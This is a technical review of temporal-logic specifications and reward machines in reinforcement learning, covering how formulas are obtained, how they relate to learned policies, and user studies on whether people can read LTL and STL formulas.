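The figures from Bayat and colleagues probably understate how well current models would do on a typical robot task. The researchers generated formulas at random, with up to 80 symbols, and had language models paraphrase a literal English version of each. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and most were much more complex than "fetch the coffee, then go to the office". Faulty paraphrases also caused some of the failures. A person reviewed each sentence that no model could translate, and these reviews led to changes in 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten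 percentage points. Newer models may also do better.

However, this test used placeholders such as "prop3" instead of real events, so the models didn't have to work out which label a word referred to. On VLTL-Bench, which does test this step, accuracy dropped severely. If a translator gets the structure right but attaches "coffee" to the label for the tea machine, the formula rewards fetching tea.

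Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, translate instructions with a small classifier instead of generating text. The classifier answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it names a place to visit and which place, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. Every output is well-formed, and on instructions for a mining rover the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model. But the version with fixed questions can only express requirements that its questions cover. If an instruction contains another kind, the formula may leave it out and still look complete. A second version handles more complex instructions by building the formula level by level from the outermost operator, so an early mistake affects every level below it.

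A person can also check the translation. In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program with fixed grammar rules turns the formula back into English, and the user must confirm the English before the system builds a controller. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) instead has the language model explain which phrase of the requirement each part of the formula represents. The fixed rules are safer in one respect, because a model that has misunderstood the requirement may give an explanation with the same mistake. Both methods rely on people noticing the error.

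### Machines learned from behaviour

Another way to get a formula or a reward machine is to infer it from examples. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) look for the smallest LTL formula that fits a set of demonstrations whose labels may be wrong or missing. For each demonstration, the formula must fit at least one sequence that differs from the recorded one in a few labels. A coffee delivery can therefore still count as a delivery even if the sensor missed the coffee. In tests with uncertain data, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

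In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a machine from an expert's choices, without seeing any rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories. In the corridor, an expert in cell 2 goes left at the start and, after visiting cell 0, goes right, so the machine needs at least two states. Their 2026 paper extends the method to unknown labels. It proves that the histories need be no longer than the number of environment states times the square of the largest possible number of machine states. For five cells and up to three machine states, this is 45 steps.

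Both methods recover the machine only up to policy equivalence, meaning they can't distinguish between machines that lead to the same behaviour. An expert who goes to cell 0 and then to the office may want coffee or may want to touch the left-hand wall. The difference doesn't matter in this corridor, but in a building with the coffee in the middle, one of the two machines would send the robot to the wrong place.

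Reward machines learned through exploration can also leave out part of the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. The learner finds a reward machine that requires reaching the office but not getting coffee. This reward machine fits every run the robot could have made, but it would fail if a second door let the robot reach the office without passing the coffee machine.

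Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, go furthest by learning both the labels and the automaton from raw observations and rewards. A network assigns each image or position to one of five symbols, trainable tables determine how the machine changes state, and training adjusts both to predict the rewards. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially in tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili gave the system the correct number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know.

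They describe the result as far more explainable than a recurrent network because an automaton is finite and compact, but their experiments measured only reward. The symbols have numbers instead of names, and swapping two numbers, together with their transitions, changes none of the predictions. "Symbol 3, then symbol 1" could mean coffee and then the office, or something that no single English word describes. Until someone works out what the symbols mean by looking through the images assigned to each one, nobody can compare the automaton with the intended task or add a rule such as "never wet", since there may be no symbol for a wet floor.

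In *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025), agents also learn machines from exploration, but the labels have names that refer to properties such as colour. A learned machine can therefore express "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". A person can read this, and it still applies if the number of yellow checkpoints changes. But someone has to supply a labelling function that recognises yellow.

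## What a logical reward explains about the learned policy

If the labels are reliable and the formula matches the designer's intention, anyone who can read the formula can understand the reward. Whether they also understand the policy depends on how the designer uses the formula. The formula explains the least about the learned policy when it is used for potential-based shaping, the method that interferes least with the task.

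### Why policy invariance limits explanation

Suppose two designers each train a robot in the corridor with the wet floor. One derives potentials from G ¬wet ("never cross a wet floor") and the other from F wet ("eventually cross a wet floor"). By the invariance theorem, neither shaping changes the optimal policy, which is to walk through the water. If both robots learn this policy, an observer who explained each robot's route by its formula would give opposite explanations for identical behaviour.

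The argument doesn't apply to a formula that defines the task reward. If the designer replaced F(coffee ∧ F office) with a formula about tea, the best policy would change, so the coffee formula is part of the reason the robot goes to the coffee machine.

The optimal policies may still happen to satisfy a formula used only for shaping. The table gives an example of each possibility. It also gives the return lost by imposing the formula as a hard rule, which is the best return overall minus the best return among policies that satisfy the formula.

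| Optimal policies that satisfy the formula | Example | What is true of an optimal robot | Cost of imposing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | F(coffee ∧ F office), without the gamble | It delivers the coffee | 0 |
| Some | G ¬wet, if the side passage is as short as the wet route | It may or may not get wet | 0 |
| None | G ¬wet, with the ten-move detour | It gets wet | 0.590 − 0.387 = 0.203 |

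If all optimal policies satisfy the formula, the formula correctly describes the robot's behavior. But a reader can't tell from the shaping reward whether they all do. Someone has to solve the task or check the finished policy to find out.

If only some optimal policies satisfy the formula, imposing it makes the robot more predictable without reducing the return, so a designer who cares about explanation has good reason to impose it. If no optimal policy satisfies it, a reader who trusts the formula will predict the wrong behaviour, as with the cleaning robot that should keep a human in view. A shield would make the prediction correct, but in the corridor it reduces the return by about a third. The rule then also explains the detour, because the robot would take the short route without it.

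### When training stops early

In practice, training often stops before an agent reaches an optimal policy, and the formula may then affect the policy it has learned. Suppose the potential is 0.5 until the robot first steps on the wet floor and 0 from then on. In cell 1 with the coffee, the robot can step into the water or enter the side passage. If its Q-table starts at zero, the first update moves the entry for the water towards −0.5 and the entry for the passage towards −0.05, so the robot at first prefers the passage. After full training, the entries are 0.310 and 0.031, and it prefers the water. If training stopped early enough, the robot would follow the rule against stepping on the wet floor, even though the optimal policy breaks it.

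An experiment with language models suggests that such differences can be large. A reward model trained on human preferences usually gives these models one score for a whole response. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, spread this score over the response's tokens, the words or parts of words that the language model produces one at a time. They used SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each token contributed to the score, and proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy.

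On a dataset of helpful dialogues, models trained with the best mixture of SHAP and LIME scored 6.58 on average, compared with 5.94 for models trained with a single score at the end. SHAP alone gave 5.91 and LIME alone 5.86. Some of the gain may come from the search for the best mixture, which compared 25 settings on validation data. The rewards that Koo and colleagues call explainable help explain the reward model's score, but they don't show why the language model chose a particular word.

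To test whether shaping with a formula affects the learned policy, a researcher could train three groups of agents on the same task reward for the same number of steps. One group would have no shaping, one would have potentials from the formula, and one would have equally large potentials from an unrelated or opposite formula. The researcher would then compare how often policies with similar task returns satisfy the formula. If the groups differ, longer training would show whether the difference fades. A lasting difference could mean that several policies are equally good, or that some agents are stuck on a suboptimal policy.

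### Making the reward simpler

Shaping can make a reward harder to interpret. If the designer uses the optimal value function V* as the potential, the agent only needs to look one step ahead, but nearly every state then has its own reward. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) introduces EXPRD, a method for designing rewards that are informative but nonzero in only a few states.

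EXPRD assumes a teacher who already knows an optimal policy π for the original reward. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from the first action a and the h steps after it, if the agent follows π from the second step on. The gap

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

measures how strongly the reward favours the best action within that time. EXPRD compares it with δ*(s, a), the gap over an unlimited time under the original reward, and defines

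informativeness = −Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)).

The sum runs over all states, all suboptimal actions and several values of h. At the start of the corridor, δ* for moving right is 0.590 − 0.478 = 0.112. With the original reward, neither first move earns anything, so for h = 0 the gap is 0, which falls short of δ* by 0.112. With V* as the potential, the gap doesn't fall short.

The algorithm starts with rewards only in the goal states. It then adds one state at a time, choosing the one that raises informativeness most, up to a limit the designer sets. For each set of states, it calculates the best reward values such that every policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one. This is weaker than ordinary policy invariance, because some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal. That could help explanation by leaving fewer policies the agent might learn,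 without reducing the return.

The first test used a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. In 10% of moves, the agent took a different action from the one it chose. Devidze (2024) reports in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* how many episodes Q-learning needed to reach 75% and 95% of the total expected reward, based on averages over 40 runs.

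| Reward | States with a nonzero reward | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Shaping with V* | 49 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-written, with five subgoals | 6 | Never | Never |
| EXPRD with the same five subgoals | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD with five subgoals it chose itself | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| EXPRD without a limit | 49 | 48 | 90 |

EXPRD chose five subgoals, including the doorways between the rooms. With the reward it designed around them, the agent learned 25 times faster than with the original reward, but needed 55 times as many episodes as with shaping by V*. The hand-written reward, which gave 1 for the best action in each subgoal state and −1 for the other actions, led the agent to a suboptimal policy.

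The second test resembles the coffee task. An agent on a line had to pick up a key near the left end and take it to a goal at the right end. To design the reward, EXPRD divided the line into 20 segments and tracked whether the agent had the key, which gave 40 simplified states. The agent didn't learn the task with the original reward, but it did with rewards in only five of these states besides the goal. One of the new rewards was a large bonus for picking up the key. The designed rewards also helped in a further test with a neural network as the policy, although Devidze warns that policy invariance might not hold there.

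The number of states with nonzero reward is a crude measure of how readable a reward is. In the corridor, the potentials 0, 0.5 and 0 for the three automaton states produce nonzero shaping rewards in five of the eight states where the robot has to act. This reward is dense by EXPRD's measure, but the three potentials describe it completely. Neither test involved people reading the rewards, and Devidze leaves both user studies and rewards with a temporal-logic structure to future work.

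### What the automaton state reveals

An automaton's state also shows people how much of the task a running agent has completed and which subgoal comes next.

A person with access to the Q-values can also compare the same cell in different automaton states. These are the values in cell 2, without the gamble:

| Automaton state | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee | 0.590 | 0.478 |
| Coffee | 0.729 | 0.900 |

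The best action changes with the automaton state, so the policy uses its memory of the coffee. If a trained network gave almost the same values in both rows, it would probably not be using the automaton state. With potential-based shaping, the designer has to add the potential back before comparing values between rows, because shaping subtracts a different amount from each row.

However, the automaton's state shows what the formula still requires, which may not be what the robot is trying to do. A robot about to gamble in cell 2 is in "no coffee", but it is not trying to reach the machine. A robot that paces up and down with its coffee stays in "coffee" however long it delays. The subgoal is a better guide to what the agent is trying to do if each subtask has a separate policy, because the choice of subtask then determines which policy is in control. Saulières cites three works of this kind,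 in which a planner chooses among symbolic actions and a learned policy carries out each one.

Within a single automaton state or subtask, the policy is usually still a neural network. An observer may know that the robot is going to the coffee machine but not why it stopped beside a chair. Making the policy itself readable requires other methods.

### Policies that people can read

One option is to make the policy a small decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the state and ends in an action. *SPOT* (2025) argues that people can understand such a tree because they can follow the path to a decision by hand and each test on the path makes sense by itself. But finding the best tree of limited size is known to be hard.

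An automaton can help here because its state may provide the information the tree has to branch on. In the corridor, a tree that tests only whether the robot has coffee earns the full 0.590. A policy based only on the cell number earns at most about 0.16, even if it chooses actions at random with the best possible probabilities. A logical reward can therefore make readable policies more practical.

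Many researchers train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. Saulières counts 34 works that imitate an opaque policy in a readable form, half of them with decision trees, and 10 that train a tree directly. An imitation explains the original only where the two agree. If they agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, they agree throughout a six-move delivery 94% of the time, but throughout a 100-move task only 37%. The designer can avoid this problem by using the tree itself to control the robot, though the tree may earn a lower return than the network.

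*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures this trade-off separately in many environments. It converts trained networks into linear rules, trees with between 4 and 128 nodes, and smaller networks. The choice of baseline matters in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the usual threshold for success was a reward of 3,800 but the expert network earned only 2,200. A tree that also earned 2,200 would miss that threshold even though making the policy readable had not reduced its reward.

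A tree copied from a network may itself be too large to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify such trees step by step and run the policy after each proposed change to measure its return, so the designer has a record of how each simplification affects the return. On classic control problems and simulated robots, their trees became consistently simpler while performance stayed high. None of these methods depends on where the reward came from, so a designer could also apply them to an agent trained with a reward machine, provided the tree's inputs include the machine's state.

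### Explaining a shield

It may be easier to explain which actions are unsafe than to explain the whole policy. A shield is usually a large table of the actions allowed in each state, and a person who looks up a blocked action finds no reason for the block. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this table with explanations at three levels:

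- A decision tree classifies the current state by risk. In a "safe" state every action is allowed, in a "critical" state only some are, in a "dangerous" state every action is too risky, and in an "unsafe" state the violation has already happened.
- For critical and dangerous states, a smaller tree explains which actions the shield allows.
- For a blocked action, a diagram shows what could happen next, even if the agent took the safest available action at every later step.

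In one test, an agent crossed a slippery frozen lake with holes in it, and the shield allowed a risk of at most 0.075. The shield blocked a move north from one cell. The diagram showed paths into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, which is above the limit and so enough to justify the block.

The table gives the sizes for a simulated car on a highway and an aircraft on a taxiway. Tree size is the number of nodes, and the last column is an average.

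| Environment | Shield entries | One tree for the whole shield | Tree for states | Tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Splitting the explanation helped most where the speed could vary, because a single tree was already small at a fixed speed. The tree for states classifies every state of the model correctly, unlike imitations that sometimes disagree with the original. Using it also involves no trade-off, because the trained agent still chooses among the allowed actions. But the tree doesn't explain that choice. A driver could learn why the car may not change lanes, but not why it accelerated when braking was also allowed.

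Small trees also depend on having useful features to test. In the lake environment, users supplied some of these features, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability only by tree size.

### Formulas inferred from behaviour

A policy may not follow the formula used to train it, so a researcher can look for a formula that fits what the policy does. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) uses LTL for this, partly because people can use such formulas to predict behavior, for example that the agent will eventually take a certain action under certain conditions. The formula can also be summarized in ordinary language.

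For environments with randomness, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, infer formulas with probabilities attached. In an office world with coffee and decorations, one such formula is

P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration],

which requires the agent to deliver the coffee with probability at least 0.9 and to avoid the decorations with probability at least 0.9. Their program, PriTL, receives a set of good policies and a set of bad ones, together with a model of the environment. It goes through LTL formulas from the shortest upwards and calculates how likely each policy is to satisfy them. It then looks for a probability threshold that separates the good policies from the bad ones, and combines several formulas if no single one is enough.

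The resulting formula explains how the good policies differ from the bad ones, which may be much less than what the good policies do. In the corridor, P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] separates walking from gambling, which succeeds only 70% of the time. But the shorter formulas P≥0.9[F office] and P≥0.9[F coffee] also separate them, though each mentions only one of the two places. To get the full task, the researcher would have to add a bad policy that visits the two places in the wrong order. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, found a similar ambiguity for STL, where different formulas classified the same data about equally well.

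Formulas inferred from a learned policy could still reveal behaviour that the shaping formula doesn't show. If a designer shaped the corridor robot with G ¬wet and the formula inferred from its behaviour was F wet, the conflict would be obvious.

### Searching for examples

People can also use temporal logic to ask for examples of what an agent does. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) finds video clips of a trained agent that match a user's query. The user chooses from menus how the clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For a simulated car, a user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the agent no longer behind a car at some point in between. The menus for this environment allow 30,000 queries.

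The program translates each query into an LTLf formula φ and builds an automaton for "eventually φ". It runs this automaton through a recording until it accepts, which marks the end of a matching clip. It then runs a reversed automaton for φ backwards from that point to find the clip's beginning. The search needs at most two passes through the recording and took 0.19 seconds on average. The agent can be a black box, but an expert has to define the facts that queries can use, such as "behind another car".

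In the corridor, a user could ask for clips in which the robot goes from the coffee machine to the office without getting wet. If there are none, the user could ask for clips in which it gets wet. The user has to work out the reason from the examples, and a lack of examples proves little. If the robot fails in one episode in 1,000, a library of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no failure.

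### Proof compared with explanation

Model checking can rule out failures that don't appear in any recording. Once the policy is fixed, the environment becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. A model checker combines this chain with the formula's automaton and calculates the probability of satisfying the formula. The result holds only for the model, so it could be wrong in a real building if the robot sometimes drops its cup and the model doesn't include that.

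A proof of this kind can establish that the robot will deliver the coffee, but it doesn't explain why the robot makes any particular move. Someone who understands exactly why the robot turned left in cell 2 might still not know whether it always reaches the office.

Some verification tools do produce explanations. Amitai and colleagues describe query checking, in which an engineer writes a formula with a gap, such as G(? → X fail), and the tool looks for a condition that always leads to failure at the next step. For the robot that takes the wet route, the engineer could use the query G(? → X wet), and "in cell 1 with coffee" would be a correct answer. The engineer then knows when the robot will get wet. To understand why it doesn't take the side passage, the engineer also needs the values of the two moves, 0.810 for the water and 0.531 for the passage.

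## Whether people can read the formulas

A formula can explain a reward or a policy only to someone who understands the formula. In experiments, people, including experts, frequently misjudged formulas, though researchers often assume that people understand them. The error rate depended heavily on what people had to do with the formula.

### Checking a specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification that restricted blue's moves. Participants had to decide whether blue would always win if it followed the specification. The three possible answers are shown here with corridor formulas, where "winning" means getting coffee and then reaching the office.

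| Answer | Corridor example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | F(coffee ∧ F office) | Every sequence that satisfies it wins. |
| Invalid, because blue can lose | F coffee ∧ F office | The robot may go to the office first. |
| Invalid, because no plan fits | F coffee ∧ G ¬coffee | The formula contradicts itself. |

Each person answered 30 questions. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%.

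Participants did tend to approve. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the corridor, such a person would approve F coffee ∧ F office because the six-move delivery satisfies it. This habit is dangerous in a safety check because people miss the behaviour the check is meant to find.

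The specifications came in three formats: a formula, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main difficulty. This result also casts some doubt on systems that turn a formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it, such as the one by Bayat and colleagues. Their users have an easier task, though, because they only compare the English with an instruction they wrote themselves.

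Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, although all of them had between 17 and 49 symbols. People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants most familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong, though with so few people the test could have missed a small difference in confidence.

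Siu and colleagues also reviewed papers published between 2012 and 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 25 that claimed people could interpret their specifications, three cited social science research to support their approach, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Some later papers, including those by Rieder and colleagues on shields and by Dewidar and Umili on learned machines, also didn't test it on anyone else.

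The experiment doesn't show that formulas are harder to understand than the alternatives, because the participants didn't see a hand-written reward function or the weights of a neural network. They might have done even worse with either.

### Working through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether doing exercises, which teachers often find more effective than reading, would help people check specifications. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from red players. This time the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid".

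A control group only answered the questions. The other two groups first had to draw paths on the grid that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
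| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. All three groups did better than chance (50%), but the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.453). Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but people had fewer answers to choose from, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they understood the specifications better.

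The exercises may still have helped somewhat. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up and compared the scores of only 13 to 15 people per group. With scores this spread out, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. It also lasted only one session, while the strongest evidence for this kind of teaching comes from courses that last a semester or more.

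Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew did not satisfy the specification. Some were off by a single step, but others ignored part of the specification or showed little effort. With feedback, the program prevented these mistakes, but accuracy was almost the same as without feedback.

The remaining errors in the feedback group must be mostly wrong approvals. To answer "invalid", people in that group needed a losing path that the program had confirmed was allowed, and they gave up on only 8 of 160 questions. So a typical wrong answer came from someone who understood the specification well enough to draw three good paths that satisfied it, but missed a bad path that also satisfied it. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine a robot that wanted to get caught and look for a way it could succeed.

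### Common misreadings

People also misunderstand the operators themselves. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker at a robot planning talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience didn't notice. They collected typical errors from 90 students, then tested another 57 students, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

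When participants translated formulas into English, 23% to 24% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers' answers were wrong. Writing formulas was harder: 47% of the students' answers and 28% of the researchers' were wrong. Replacing the language models that translate instructions into logic with human experts would therefore not eliminate errors. Four mistakes stand out, shown here with examples from robots and cars instead of the coloured lights in most of the tests:

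- *Forgetting that "until" needs an ending.* Many people thought "stable U released" would also be true if the arm held on forever. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made this mistake when describing formulas, as did two of the researchers.
- *Reading too much into "until".* Some people thought the grip had to stop being stable at the moment of release. The formula allows it to remain stable.
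- *Leaving out "always".* This was the most common error in writing formulas. "Request → F answer" concerns only a request at the first step, so a robot rewarded for satisfying it could ignore every later one. The correct formula is G(request → F answer).
- *Assuming that "eventually" picks out the first occasion.* To say that a car visits a petrol station exactly once, someone might write F(station ∧ X G ¬station). But this only requires a last visit, so a car that stops there ten times also satisfies it. The correct formula is ¬station U (station ∧ X G ¬station). Four of the researchers' answers contained this error.

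Finite sequences cause further problems. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included the LTLf formula

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)),

which says that whenever the light is red, it goes off at the next step and is red again at the one after. Over an infinite sequence, a blinking light satisfies this. Over a finite one, the light can never be red at all, because every red step requires another two steps later and the sequence eventually runs out. Seven answers missed this, including one from a researcher at a symposium on LTLf.

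This later study compared how often people made mistakes in three kinds of task. The first three groups answered questions about LTLf, often alongside ordinary LTL, and the last two answered questions only about LTL.

| Group | Judging whether a run satisfies a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course that used LTLf | 2% wrong | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 3% | 16% | 25% |
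| 24 researchers, mostly from the symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners who had only read a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers did worse than the students taking the LTLf course, but the comparison is a little unfair. The students had just had a lecture on LTLf and did the questions as homework, while the researchers initially had 15 minutes at a conference. Only 11 of the researchers described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf in particular.

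*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that builds wrong answers from the misconceptions in these catalogues. For example, it might offer "request → F answer" alongside the correct version, which includes "always". If a learner chooses the wrong one, the tutor shows a run on which the two formulas differ. After five wrong answers, it explains the misconception that seems most likely.

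By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common misconception involved a missing "always" and accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. These figures don't show whether people's understanding improved as they used the tutor.

### One run or every run

In every group, judging a single run was easier than describing or writing a formula. Checking a specification is harder still because it requires thinking about every run the specification allows. Siu and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern among students learning Z, another specification language. The students recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

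People's poor results on checking specifications therefore don't rule out simpler uses of a formula. For example, a display could show that a robot has the coffee and still has to reach the office. The viewer would have to follow only one run, and the automaton already tracks the remaining steps. This is probably much easier than deciding whether a formula prevents every failure, but none of these experiments tested it.

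They also didn't ask people to predict what a trained agent would do. Participants could assume that the player obeyed the specification. If a formula is used only for potential-based shaping, the agent may learn to violate it, so even someone who understands the formula perfectly could predict the wrong behaviour.

The games were artificial too. Participants had never seen them before, and mistakes could only reduce a payment of at most $50. An engineer who knows a robot well might notice a dangerous omission more easily, or might approve too quickly because they are used to the robot working. The engineer could also use a model checker, which can automatically answer questions like those in the games.

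Hurley and colleagues defined success as winning a game because they needed questions with objectively correct answers. In practice, people are most needed where nobody has defined success exactly. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with a goal as simple as winning, they will probably do worse with more complicated ones.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

If people are fairly good at judging one run but poor at finding the run that goes wrong, a computer could find it for them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that does this. A language model turns an instruction into several candidate formulas. PICK then looks for runs that satisfy some candidates but not others, and the user accepts or rejects each run. PICK drops a candidate once two of the user's judgements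 conflict with it. If none is left, the user knows that the candidates were wrong or the instruction was unclear.

Suppose the candidates are F(coffee ∧ F office) and F coffee ∧ F office. A user who rejects a run that goes to the office first gives evidence against the second formula without having to understand nested operators. Siu and colleagues had similarly recommended letting people compare several specifications and see example runs.

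The clearest evidence comes from regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences of characters and can also be used to build reward machines. Prasad and colleagues gave four tasks to three groups of 50 people, all with experience in programming and regular expressions. One group chose an expression from a list. The other two judged examples, with the list either visible or hidden.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
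|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% correct | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables in a program | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains were large and statistically significant for words and dates. For times, the gain was significant only when the list was hidden, and for variable names it was not significant. The list for the dates task had no correct expression, so the right outcome was to eliminate every expression. Someone who wrongly rejected good examples could also reach that outcome, so the figures may overstate the benefit for dates.

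For LTL, Prasad and colleagues report that novices using PICK matched people with training in the field. The trained people had taken part in the earlier misconception studies, where they had to write formulas themselves. Choosing between ready-made candidates is easier, especially as the correct formula was always among them. Even so, the result suggests that people can select the right formula without being able to read it. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues report that selecting a formula took a median of 8 to 13 judgements per problem, depending on the number of candidates.

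Hurley and colleagues suggest another kind of example for STL, runs that satisfy the formula by only a small margin, which a designer may not have thought of. Any such method requires runs that people can judge at a glance. This is easy with a few coloured lights, but a real robot's run may last thousands of steps, and someone would have to decide which steps to show.
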